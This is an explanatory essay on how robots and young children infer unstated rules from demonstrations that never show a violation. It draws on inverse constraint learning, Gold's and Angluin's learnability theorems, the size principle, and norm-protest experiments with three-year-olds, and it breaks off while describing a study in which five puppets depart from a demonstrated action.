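# Inferring unstated behavioral constraints from demonstrations that never show a violation

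## Rules that demonstrations follow but never state

A guest who makes toast in someone else's kitchen usually does so without breaking any plates, and the host would find it odd to ask for this beforehand. The guest is following an unstated rule. People learn many of their rules by watching others and working out what they avoid, and engineers have been trying to build machines that can do the same. This is hard because people don't display the rules they follow. An onlooker sees the toast and the unbroken plates, and has to decide whether the plates affected how the guest behaved.

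Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the kitchen example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, then replace the guest with a household robot. They point out that the rule against smashing plates is implicit and applies to every task. A robot that avoids smashing plates while making toast but smashes them while clearing the table has learned the wrong rule.

### Why people leave the rules unwritten

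Some limits are easy to write down, such as the maximum torque that each joint of a robot may exert, which the robot's controller can then enforce. Kim and colleagues argue that a rule about plates is different because it is hard to express mathematically and because the kitchen's owner is likely to forget it, since a human helper would never have needed telling. Forgetting seems the harder problem to solve. A better language for writing rules would help an owner who knows what to ask for, but not one who thinks of the rule only after the robot has dropped a plate.

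Even an owner who remembered every rule would have to list a great many. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, call it impractical for a user to program in every constraint that a robot should obey across all its tasks. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has to avoid the scene of an accident on every trip, and nobody could have listed that location in advance.

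Other limits depend on the circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway. A small gap between cars is enough in slow, dense traffic and decent weather, but fast traffic on a wet, emptier road requires a larger one. An experienced driver adjusts the gap without using a formula and may not be able to state one.

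Many rules of ordinary social life also work without being stated or written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions the rules about how close to stand to someone while talking, and how loudly to talk. A newcomer has to notice that a rule governs the behavior, then infer what the rule is and to whom it applies. Children do much of this without anyone deliberately teaching them.

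Inferring a rule is still not preferable to writing it down when that is possible. Anyone can check a written torque limit by reading it, but an inferred limit is a guess about someone else's reasons.

### Demonstrations, constraints and norms

A demonstration is recorded or observed behavior that a learner is meant to learn from. In robotics it is usually a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states (where things are) and actions (what the agent does). Chou and colleagues define a demonstration as satisfying every constraint and having a cost no more than a fixed proportion above that of the best possible solution. But people sometimes break rules, so it is safer to define "demonstration" neutrally and call a demonstration compliant when it breaks none of the rules in force. A learner who sees only compliant demonstrations has examples of allowed behavior but none labelled as forbidden.

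A constraint is a limit on which actions or states are allowed, regardless of the task or its reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent it as a set of forbidden state-action pairs. A constraint can rule out a state, an action in every state, or all pairs that share some feature. Their example is a general-purpose model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road might never exceed 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. Both limits are constraints, and they look the same to an observer who sees only the trajectories, because the higher values never appear in either case.

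A norm is a rule, upheld by a social group, about what people ought, may or must not do. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, say it is crucial that norms have binding force, giving people reason to act in certain ways, and that they apply alike to everyone who takes part in a practice. Norms differ from physical limits in that other drivers may object to speeding, but nobody reproaches a small engine for accelerating slowly. Children grasp some of this difference fairly early. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, cite interviews in which five-year-olds distinguished the rule that one can't take a bath in clothes from the fact that humans cannot fly, and knew that only the rule could be broken. Rakoczy and colleagues also distinguish what one typically does from what one ought to do. A record of behavior shows what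 people typically do, but a learner has to infer what they ought to do. A learner can be right about where people walk without having any view on whether they would mind someone walking elsewhere.

The nominal reward, a term from Scobee and Sastry, is the known goal of the task without the hidden constraint. It can be as simple as reaching the destination in the least time. It can also come from earlier behavior. Scobee and Sastry estimated a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used later walks to detect an obstacle that had appeared there. A candidate rule is one of the possible rules the learner is choosing between. Inverse constraint learning means inferring constraints from behavior that obeys them, usually with the demonstrator's reward known.

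Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that researchers commonly take the reward as given to make the problem manageable. This is often reasonable for a robot fetching things, but it is a larger assumption for a child watching adults, whose goals may be as unclear as their rules.

### Prohibition, permission and obligation

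According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the traditional view holds that every act is exactly one of obligatory, impermissible or optional. Permissible acts include both obligatory and optional ones. One of these notions is enough to define the rest. For example, an act is obligatory if not doing it is impermissible, and permissible if not doing it is not obligatory.

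Suppose someone borrows a friend's electric car and has to return it by noon with at least as much charge as it had before. Keeping it until the evening is prohibited, and returning it with a full battery is optional. An onlooker who sees the car come back at eleven, fully charged, may conclude that both the return time and the full battery were permissible, but can't tell from this that returning it by noon was required and fully charging it was not.

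Even that modest conclusion depends on the borrower following the rules. Deontic logicians reject the inference from "this happened" to "this is permissible" because people do impermissible things. Assuming that demonstrations are compliant makes this inference valid. The one solid piece of information such demonstrations then provide is that whatever the demonstrator did was allowed in those circumstances.

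Most work on machines deals with prohibitions. An obligation can be restated as a prohibition on omitting the required act, but it is awkward to express as a list of forbidden state-action pairs. For example, "Wash your hands at some point before serving the food" concerns the whole sequence of events, and no single moment of serving reveals a violation unless the state also records whether the hands are clean. Liu and colleagues describe a more expressive kind of constraint, defined on entire trajectories, which can represent such rules.

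### Choosing under a limit

The standard model behind this research is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is the agent's way of picking actions in each state, possibly with some randomness. The constrained version adds a second quantity, a cost, together with a limit on it. The agent then has to find the policy that earns the most reward on average among those whose average cost stays at or below the limit:

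maximize E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] over policies π, subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost and d is the limit. The sum Σ runs over the steps of one attempt at the task, and E is the average over many attempts under the policy π. Versions for long or endless tasks give later steps less weight, but the idea is the same.

The choice of d determines how strict the limit is. Suppose each broken plate counts as 1 toward the limit. If d is 0, the limit is hard, and a policy that has any chance of breaking a plate fails. If d is 0.1, the limit is soft, and the robot may break one plate in every ten attempts. It may also break three plates at once, provided that this happens no more than once in thirty attempts, because only the average counts. A host who says nothing about plates probably has something closer to the soft limit in mind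 and would forgive an accident, but few people would accept a soft limit on collisions for a self-driving car.

The usual problem is to find a good policy given a reward function r, a constraint function c and a limit d on c. In inverse constraint learning, the problem is to infer c from r and observed behavior.

A penalty in the reward could discourage the same behavior as a separate constraint, but it may stop working when other rewards change. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two paths to a destination. The shorter one earns a reward of 10, the longer one earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the longer. A learner might conclude that some spot on the shorter path is off limits. Or it might attach a penalty of, say, 1.5 to that spot, which lowers the shorter path's reward to 8.5 and explains the behavior equally well. If the longer path then becomes slower and earns only 8,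 the learner with the constraint still takes it, but the learner with the penalty switches to the shorter path and goes through the spot that the demonstrator avoided.

Whether folding everything into one reward is a mistake depends on what the demonstrator had in mind. People avoid some things only because they are unpleasant, and will put up with them when the detour gets long enough. Other things are strictly forbidden, and Chou and colleagues insist that collisions must be ruled out for a self-driving car, not just heavily penalized. A single reward makes training more stable, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but what is learned may not transfer to a new environment.

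### Two lines of research

Psychologists came to this problem because they needed a way to test whether young children understand rules. Interviews work with preschoolers but not with younger children. Imitation is ambiguous, because a child who copies an adult may not know that there is a right and a wrong way to do the thing. Rakoczy and colleagues therefore had a puppet make a mistake in a game that two- and three-year-olds had just learned, and recorded whether the children protested. In their first experiment, the children had already seen a violation, because the adult had also performed the wrong action and marked it as a mistake. Jensen and colleagues describe later work in which three-year-olds learned a norm just by happening to watch a confident adult who was not performing for their benefit.

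In robotics, this research more or less begins with Chou and colleagues, who set out in 2018 to learn a single constraint shared by many tasks. Scobee and Sastry cite work on learning constraints from as early as 2005, and Chou and colleagues list earlier methods that handled particular geometric shapes or learned from one task at a time. The 2018 paper added the goal of recovering a rule that would carry over to other tasks.

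The field has since split into two families of methods. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) compares them. Methods in the first family usually require the equations of the robot's motion. Those in the second don't, but they often learn by trial and error and may violate the unknown constraint while learning it. Some newer methods avoid trial and error by using recorded behavior, part of which comes from agents that may themselves have violated the constraint. Parts of the field have thus aimed to learn from compliant behavior alone without always doing so. Zhang and colleagues' own method uses only safe demonstrations, though their paper still starts from the difficulty of engineering constraints by hand.

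The two lines of research also differ in how researchers can tell whether learning has happened. An engineer who has put a wall into a simulated maze can compare the learned constraint with the real one. A psychologist has to rely on whether the child protests at a mistake, and a shy child may notice one but keep quiet.

### A cup and three routes

One small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A cup stands on the far side of a room, and three routes lead to it: straight across a rug, along the wall, and through the pantry. The nominal reward of a route is minus the number of steps it takes. The learner knows the routes and the reward, and watches ten compliant demonstrations.

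| Route | Steps | Nominal reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Along the wall | 4 | −4 | 10 |
| Through the pantry | 6 | −6 | 0 |

All ten demonstrations follow the wall. Nobody explains why, and nobody steps on the rug or opens the pantry door, so the learner never sees a violation corrected. In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner is given the reward r and must infer the constraint function c. The limit d is set to 0, so entering a forbidden place is never allowed.

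The rule may forbid walking on the rug, entering the pantry, or both. It may instead require people to keep to the wall, which in this room is equivalent to closing the other two routes but wouldn't be if someone opened a fourth. Or there may be no rule, and the people who fetch the cup just like walking along walls. The rug and the pantry have identical records in the last column of the table, so that column can't show which of them, if either, is forbidden.

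## Why compliant behavior leaves the rule undetermined

The ten trips along the wall show only allowed behavior. Each of the three routes is either allowed or forbidden, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of forbidden routes. The first trip rules out the four sets that include the wall. The remaining four forbid nothing, only the rug, only the pantry, or both the rug and the pantry. The other nine trips are consistent with all four, so they don't narrow the possibilities any further.

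Seeing people use a new route would rule out more candidate rules, but seeing them repeat a route doesn't. For example, one trip through the pantry would eliminate the two remaining candidates that close it. A building with ten routes has 1,024 candidate rules. Once the learner has seen people use three of the routes, 128 candidates remain, however many times it watches those same three.

Compliant demonstrations can show that a rule is too strict, but never that it is too permissive. Suppose the learner has settled on a rule that allows everything the real rule allows, plus the rug. Both rules allow everything a compliant person does, so no demonstration will ever contradict the learner's guess. If the learner instead wrongly thinks the pantry is closed, someone may eventually walk through it and reveal the mistake. The most permissive rule, "nothing is forbidden", fits every possible compliant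 demonstration. A learner that only eliminates contradicted rules can therefore never conclude that anything is forbidden.

### Gold's and Angluin's theorems

The classic mathematics of this problem comes from the study of language. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve by hearing only grammatical sentences, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains his answer plainly. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner receives sentences one at a time and guesses after each which language it is hearing. In what Gold called a text, every sentence presented belongs to the language, and every sentence of the language appears at least once. An informant also presents strings that don't belong and labels each string as in or out. The learner succeeds if from some point on its guess is right and never changes, even if it doesn't know that it has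 succeeded.

The proof does not depend on the items being sentences, so it also applies to a house rule about how many biscuits a guest may take. The host's supply is unlimited, and the rule may set a limit of one, two, or any higher number, or no limit. The learner watches compliant guests and notes how many each one takes.

Now imagine a trickster who chooses the guests to mislead the learner. The trickster sends guests who take one biscuit each until the learner guesses that the limit is one, which it must eventually do or it would fail in a house where the limit really is one. Then come guests who take one or two, until the learner guesses two, then guests who take up to three, and so on. If the learner settles on "no limit", the trickster keeps sending the current sort of guest forever. Those guests fit a house with a limit, so the learner is wrong. If the learner settles on a limit,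 the trickster has already moved on to guests who exceed it. If it keeps raising its guess, it never settles, even though the guests together take every possible number and the right answer is "no limit". Every learner therefore fails in at least one of these houses.

The problem is solvable with an informant, which eventually shows the learner every number, labeled as acceptable or not. The learner can assume there is no limit until it sees someone told off for taking too many, and from then on guess the largest number accepted so far, which will eventually be the right answer.

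The learner can also solve the problem if it knows that every house has some limit, because it can always guess the largest number anyone has taken so far. Gold proved the corresponding result for languages. A learner can identify any finite language from a text if it knows the language is finite, but adding a single infinite language to the possibilities makes the task impossible.

In the theorem, learning is difficult because the possible languages are nested inside one another without end. People often misread it as being about complexity, but Johnson points out that the languages' internal structure and sheer number are irrelevant. An infinite collection of languages that share no sentences is easy to learn, since one sentence identifies the language. Giving the learner a clever bias or a better memory doesn't help, because the proof covers every learner.

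In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when positive examples suffice. In Johnson's statement of the condition, every language L in the collection must contain a finite set of sentences T, called a telltale, such that no language in the collection includes all of T while being a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without risk of being too permissive, because no stricter candidate fits. For "at most four biscuits", a single guest taking four is a telltale. "No limit" has no telltale, because among any finite number of guests someone took the most, perhaps 31, and the stricter rule "at most 31" also fits.

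The eight candidate rules about the cup pass Angluin's test, as any finite collection does, and the telltale for each rule is the full set of routes it allows. A learner that always guessed the strictest rule that fit would find the right one if people eventually used every allowed route. Gold's definition of a text guarantees that every allowed route eventually appears, but real demonstrations carry no such guarantee. Someone who can reach the cup in four steps along the wall has little reason to take six through the pantry, so the pantry route may never appear in the record even if it is allowed.

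### Sentences that nobody says

English speakers say both "give a museum a painting" and "give a painting to a museum". They also say "donate a painting to a museum", but not "donate a museum a painting". A child who has heard the other three could easily produce the fourth. Children generalize beyond the sentences they have heard, and adults seldom correct their grammar, yet children still learn exceptions like this one. Linguists call this Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who set it out in 1979.

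Johnson discusses a general version of the open rug problem, known as the logical problem of language acquisition. A child learning English could acquire a language with all the sentences of English plus some extra ones, such as "Kicked Mary the boy". If nobody told her the extra sentences were wrong, she would have no way of finding out.

One answer is that children are born with restrictions on which grammars they will consider, which keep them from adopting a rule that is too broad. Many cognitive scientists have taken Gold's theorem as support for this view. Others reply that absence can be evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Johnson quotes, suggests that children predict what adults will say next and count a failed prediction against the rule that produced it. A child who keeps expecting "donated the museum a painting" and keeps hearing "donated a painting to the museum" has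 a reason to drop her rule, even though nobody has corrected her.

Johnson accepts that this could solve the children's problem but denies that it affects Gold's theorem, which also covers learners that use such indirect evidence. The trickster with the biscuits can withhold the larger numbers until the learner decides they are forbidden.

But nobody arranges a child's conversations in this way, and Johnson questions whether the theorem has much to do with children. Gold required success on every possible sequence of sentences, however strange, and set no deadline. Children only have to cope with normal surroundings and can end up with a language that is merely close to their parents', but they have to learn it within a few years and, by an estimate Johnson cites, from about 4.3 million sentences. He compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth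 of arithmetic, a limit that has never been a problem for people using calculators. The comparison seems fair, and it should hold for household rules too, since guests don't usually try to mislead an onlooker.

Chater and Vitányi (2006) answered the pessimism about learning from positive examples with an ideal learner that picks whichever hypothesis gives the shortest description of what it has heard. The cup example shows why such a learner would disfavor a permissive rule. If the rule allows only the route along the wall, a record of ten trips needs no further detail once the rule is known. If it allows three equally likely routes, the record must specify which one each person took, which takes about 1.6 bits per trip, or 16 bits in all. Stating the stricter rule may take a few more bits, but it only has to be stated once.

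### The size principle

The absence of a behavior from demonstrations is evidence of a rule against it only to the extent that the behavior would otherwise have appeared. The size principle makes this precise. If examples come from what a rule allows, each new example adds support for the narrowest rule that fits them all. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) is the usual reference for this principle.

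Suppose everyone who fetches the cup chooses among the open routes at random, with equal probability. Each trip then follows the wall with probability 1 if that is the only open route, 1/2 if two routes are open, and 1/3 if three are. For three independent trips along the wall, the likelihoods are 1, (1/2)³ = 1/8 and (1/3)³ = 1/27. In general, n examples have likelihood (1/k)ⁿ under a rule that allows k equally likely options, so the advantage of the smaller set grows exponentially with n.

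Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into degrees of belief:

P(rule | trips) ∝ P(trips | rule) × P(rule)

P(rule) is the learner's belief in the rule before it saw anything, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. A learner that starts with equal belief in every rule arrives at these figures:

| Open routes | Likelihood of three wall trips | Belief after three trips | Belief after ten trips |
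|---|---|---|---|
| Wall only | 1 | 77.7% | 99.8% |
| Wall and rug | 1/8 | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| Wall and pantry | 1/8 | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| All three | 1/27 | 2.9% | under 0.01% |

After three trips, the learner assigns a combined probability of 87 percent to the two rules, out of four, that close the pantry. Elimination alone could not settle whether the pantry was closed. The learner now favors closure because it also assumes that people would have used the pantry if they could.

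May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with dice. A friend on the telephone picks a die from a collection of dice with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, getting a number below six each time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

Children seem to reason similarly about words. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes a study in which three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, but those who heard it applied to three Dalmatians restricted it to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to have spots. Lopez states that this inference depends on expecting the examples to be random and representative.

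### Where the assumption fails

Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012) distinguish strong sampling, in which someone deliberately generates the data as positive examples of a concept, from weak sampling, in which the data arise without that restriction. The size principle does not apply under weak sampling.

Suppose that instead of watching, the learner asks the host whether it may walk along the wall, and the host says yes. Under all four surviving rules, the host would say yes with probability 1, so asking twice more leaves each rule at the 25 percent it had after the first answer. Because the learner chose to ask about the wall, the question is no evidence about the rug. Similarly, some visitors might have kept to the wall anyway, because they like walls or because the cup is easier to see from there. Their trips would look just like those in the table above but would not be evidence that the other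 routes are closed.

Most real cases probably fall between these two. If half of the trips are picked with equal probability from the open routes, and the other half are picked without regard to the rule but happen to comply with it, the belief in "wall only" after three trips is 62 percent instead of 78. Navarro and colleagues developed a general account that allows for such mixtures.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the choices were independent. If one person chose the wall on the first day and has repeated it out of habit ever since, ten trips provide about as much evidence as one, and the probability of "wall only" is 43 percent. A learner that treats them as ten separate choices will put that probability at 99.8 percent.

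People don't apply the size principle reliably even when it is appropriate. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that participants followed it more often when the experiment made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but even then they didn't follow it consistently. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, note that leading models of generalization predict that people draw the boundary tighter as they see more examples, while leading models of categorization predict the reverse. They found that people behaved differently in the two kinds of task, and that the effect of extra examples on generalization depended on how people assumed the examples had been chosen. So it would be risky to assume that a person watching ten trips grows more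 confident at the rate in the table.

Even when the principle applies, more data push the learner toward forbidding everything it hasn't seen, because the smallest set that fits the examples is the set of examples itself. If all ten visitors happened to wear socks and come before noon, a rule that allowed only morning trips in socks would gain support just as "wall only" did. The learner avoids this mistake if no such rule is among its candidates. For example, children who hear a word applied to three Dalmatians don't seem to consider that it might mean only those three dogs.

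A strong initial belief in a permissive rule only delays the learner's shift to a restrictive one. A learner might start out thinking it a thousand times more likely that all three routes are open than that only the wall route is. After seven trips along the wall, it will favor the wall-only rule, because each trip triples the odds of that rule and 3⁷ is 2,187. How the learner should treat actions that nobody has demonstrated or mentioned depends partly on its starting default, which likelihoods alone can't determine.

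### When the examples are violations

In moral psychology, the size principle has been used most prominently to explain why people tend to read a rule against some harm as covering acts that cause the harm but not failures to prevent it, even when nobody spells out the distinction. Some philosophers and psychologists, influenced by Chomsky's linguistics, have argued that children could hardly learn such fine distinctions from experience and must be born with a moral grammar. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed instead that people could learn them. Cases of causing an outcome are a subset of cases of either causing it or letting it happen. If all the examples come from the smaller set, the size principle favors the rule that covers only that set, even when the examples are few and fit both rules.

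According to a blog post about the paper, *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. When the examples showed someone doing something that caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to people who failed to do something that would have prevented the outcome. Participants applied the rule to these omissions only when the examples included some.

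So the participants were learning from labelled violations, not from compliant behavior. In the cup example, suppose that nobody has yet fetched the cup and that the host points out three separate violations, all on the rug. If violations are equally likely on any forbidden route, the arithmetic is the same as before with "open" and "closed" exchanged, and the learner ends up 87 percent sure that the pantry is open. After three silent trips along the wall, it was 87 percent sure that the pantry was closed. The learner is lenient when it sees violations because it prefers the smallest set of forbidden routes that fits them, whereas it is strict when it sees compliance because it prefers the smallest set of allowed routes.

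The result of Nichols and colleagues therefore bears on how children acquire rules from adults who object to things, but it isn't evidence that people work out prohibitions by watching others obey them. May mentions a corpus of recorded conversations which suggests that adults mostly tell children what to do or not do, and rarely what to prevent. May also objects that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as leaving debts unpaid, emails unanswered and dishes unwashed. A theory of moral learning must also explain how people come to see those as wrong.

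The same contrast between smaller and larger sets applies to whom a rule covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults an island with about a hundred inhabitants. In all but one version of the study, two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, shared the island, and about a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video then identified four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. If the rule applied to everyone and the video had selected violators at random, the chance that all four would come from a group making up 20 percent of the island would be below 1 in 600, compared with about 40 percent for a group making up 80 percent. In line with these odds, the adults applied the rule to the other group in 28 percent of cases when the violators came from the small group and in 48 percent when they came from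 the large one.

The shift was much smaller than the odds would justify, and Partington and colleagues found that people favored rules covering everyone more than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took account of group size, while five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to both groups regardless of size. Here too the participants saw labelled violations, so they didn't have to infer that a rule existed.

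*Learning social rules* raises a different worry, that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary like these invented ones. Someone who asks what a rule is for can extend it to other cases where it serves the same purpose, or notice that it fails to serve its purpose and needs changing. If the host put the rug off limits to keep mud off it, the rule presumably covers wheeling a bicycle across it, even if every example of a violation involved shoes. Extending the rule this way is sensible, but it requires guessing the purpose, and a learner that has seen only trips along the wall has little evidence of what it is.

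### Expectations learned from other rules

The size principle should need several examples to have much effect. If a rule against causing harm covers half as many cases as a rule that also includes allowing it, one example favors the narrower rule by only two to one. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017) point out in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single violation was enough for participants in the 2016 experiments to conclude that a rule covered only acts. Participants must have already expected rules to cover only acts when they saw the example.

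Ayars and Nichols proposed that people learn this expectation from the other rules they know, most of which are about acts, rather than being born with it. They call it an overhypothesis, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for a belief about what a whole family of hypotheses tends to be like. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one color in each will draw one blue marble from a new bag and expect the rest to be blue.

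To test this, Ayars and Nichols varied which rules people learned first. In one study, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one, and then saw a new rule. The second group was more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In another study, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In a final study, participants who had seen laws that held people responsible even for accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

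These studies make it plausible that people learn their usual expectation from experience, since a few examples in a laboratory can shift it. Ayars and Nichols claim only that people might learn it this way, and the studies don't rule out an inborn bias that experience then adjusts.

Although their participants also learned from violations, an overhypothesis could keep a learner that sees only compliance from inferring too strict a rule. Suppose the learner has seen many houses and never found more than one closed route in a room. It can then reject the rule that only the wall is open, which the size principle would otherwise favor. After three wall trips, it assigns a probability of 13 percent to nothing being closed and 44 percent each to only the rug or only the pantry being closed. Further trips along the wall will shrink the 13 percent, but the rug and the pantry will remain equally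 likely to be the closed route.

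## How young children infer a norm from a single action

After watching an adult push a block across a board just once, three-year-olds will often object when a puppet tilts the board instead, even though a single example is only weak evidence for a narrow rule under the size principle. Some psychologists argue that these children know something that makes one act more informative than the principle suggests, while others argue that the objections mean less than they seem to.

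### The protest method

Rakoczy and colleagues based one of their games, daxing, on pool. An experimenter used a bat to push a building block across a Styrofoam board until it fell into a gutter. She also lifted one end of the board so that the block slid in by itself, and treated this as an accident. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max came in, announced that he was going to dax, and lifted the board.

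In the control version, the experimenter presented the same two actions as equally good options and gave neither a name. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then lifted the board. His movement was the same in both versions but was a mistake in only one, so a child who disliked seeing the board lifted should have objected both times.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of protest. In normative protest, children used the vocabulary of right and wrong, as in "No! It does not go like this!" In imperative protest, they told Max what to do, as in "Take the stick!", which might express only a preference. The 24 three-year-olds produced more normative protest when Max's act was a mistake than when it wasn't. The 24 two-year-olds showed a difference only when the researchers counted imperative protest too.

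The children in this control had seen an adult lift the board as an acceptable option, so they may have kept quiet just because they had learned that lifting was fine. A second experiment removed this difference by teaching every child the same rules. Twenty-four new three-year-olds first built things with ordinary blocks, then learned a game called daxing, in which a red and blue block served as a die and players could put a block through a hole in a wall only when blue came up. Max then said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build, and started building. The children protested much more when he had said he would dax, although nothing else differed between the two cases. Two-year-olds showed the same pattern with a simpler game, but did not use normative words.

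The method partly measures how willing a child is to speak up. Before the games, Max made some practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed. Children who corrected these mistakes also protested more during the games, with a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 after adjusting for age.

An adult had also taught these children the rules, so they had more than one-sided evidence. The results show that young children can apply a learned rule to someone else, but not that they can discover one by watching.

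### One demonstration and no instruction

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, tested whether children infer a norm without instruction. Sixty-four three-year-olds from German daycare centers watched a man do something with unfamiliar objects. Nobody named a game, stated a rule or called anything right or wrong. The experimenter then said "Now, you can have that" and gave the children a turn with the objects. Finally, a puppet named Max did something different with them.

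The researchers varied two aspects of the man's behavior, creating four groups of 16 children. For two of the groups, he sat at the child's table, called her by name and made eye contact with her three times while he acted. For the other two, he was a stranger who worked at a separate table, looked at nobody and seemed to be acting for himself.

He also either recognized the objects or didn't. In the first case, he took them out of his own box and hummed confidently as he worked. In the second, he came across the box by chance, said "Huh, what's that?" and shrugged after each step as if he were making it up. He performed the same action without difficulty in both cases.

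| How the man acted | Tasks with protest, out of 4 | Children who protested at least once | Tasks fully copied, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if he knew the objects | 2.47 | 29 of 32 | 2.56 |
| As if he were improvising | 1.13 | 17 of 32 | 1.75 |

Children protested more than twice as often when the man seemed to know the objects. Whether he addressed them made no difference. Among children who saw the knowledgeable man, 15 of the 16 he addressed protested at least once, as did 14 of the 16 he ignored. This was a problem for Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that cues like eye contact and hearing their own name lead children to treat what they see next as general knowledge.

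The children also copied the man more often when he seemed knowledgeable, so they may have protested more in that condition just because they objected to anyone who acted differently from themselves. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues compared trials in which children had copied to the same extent. After copying the action fully, children protested in 70 percent of trials on average if the man had seemed knowledgeable and 42 percent if he had seemed to improvise. After copying it partially, they protested in 48 and 16 percent of trials, respectively.

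Imitation seems to matter, though it doesn't explain the whole result. Eleven children did not copy the man at all in some trials. There were 20 such trials, and a child protested in only one of them. These children may have thought either way was fine. They may also have been bored or shy, or missed what the man did, and 20 trials are too few to tell.

Sampling can explain why the children responded differently to the two kinds of demonstration. A man who knows the objects and any rules about them will choose from what the rules allow, so his choice is evidence about the rules. His choice isn't evidence about the rules if he has never seen the objects before, because he can't be following a rule about them. Schmidt and colleagues instead offer a cultural explanation. They suggest that the man's confidence marked the action as a familiar one that people in the culture perform, though they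 acknowledge that his familiarity could have come from his own past experience.

### Norms where there was no sign of one

The protests against departures from an improvised act are harder to explain. They occurred in 28 percent of trials, although the man had made it clear that he did not know what the objects were for.

Schmidt and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the warm-up had made the children suspicious of Max, who had tried to push a ball through a hole with his nose and to draw with the wrong end of a pencil. The other is that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists" who assume by default that other people's actions follow norms.

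In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello found that three-year-olds inferred norms even when an adult had given no sign of one in words or behavior, and enforced these norms on people who "broke" them. *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, describes the children as seeing rules in behavior that no norm governed, then insisting that others follow them.

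If three-year-olds find norms in actions that carry no sign of one, it is puzzling that improvisation reduced protest by more than half in the 2011 study. One possible answer is that children assume there is a norm until something suggests otherwise. A man who shrugs and says "Huh, what's that?" gives evidence that he isn't following a rule, whereas an adult who simply does something on purpose gives no such evidence. The shrugs would then have been enough to persuade many of the children, but not all, that there was no norm. The act probably has to look deliberate, since Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) note that children protest more when a puppet departs from an intentional act than from an unintentional one.

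The 2011 experiment also had no baseline. Every child saw a demonstration before Max acted, so the results do not show how many would have objected to anything done by a puppet that had made mistakes before. They also do not show whether children treat all unmentioned actions as forbidden, because Max performed only one alternative in each task.

Assuming too many norms at first may be sensible, because watching compliant people can correct a child who is too strict but not one who is too lenient. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, argue that a first guess at a norm does little harm if the child drops it when evidence contradicts it, but that peers may rebuke or shun a child who keeps demanding that others follow a rule that doesn't exist.

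A child can infer a norm from a single action only if she treats other people's behavior as evidence. In the 2011 experiment, a man did one thing with the objects and a puppet did another, so each action was supported by one performance. A child who protested took the man to be following a norm and the puppet to be violating it. She could instead have concluded that both actions were allowed. She couldn't tell which was right from the actions alone, so she must have relied on who performed them, in what order, or in what manner.

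### Five puppets in a row

Butler and colleagues tested how long children stick to a norm when people keep departing from it. Forty-eight three-year-olds, also in Germany, watched an adult perform a new action while announcing, for example, "Now I'm daxing." For half of the children, the adult sat with them, used their names and said "Look!" before she began. For the others, she was a stranger at another table who seemed to be acting for her own purposes. Five puppets then took turns doing the action, all in the same alternative way. Each child saw this procedure with two games.

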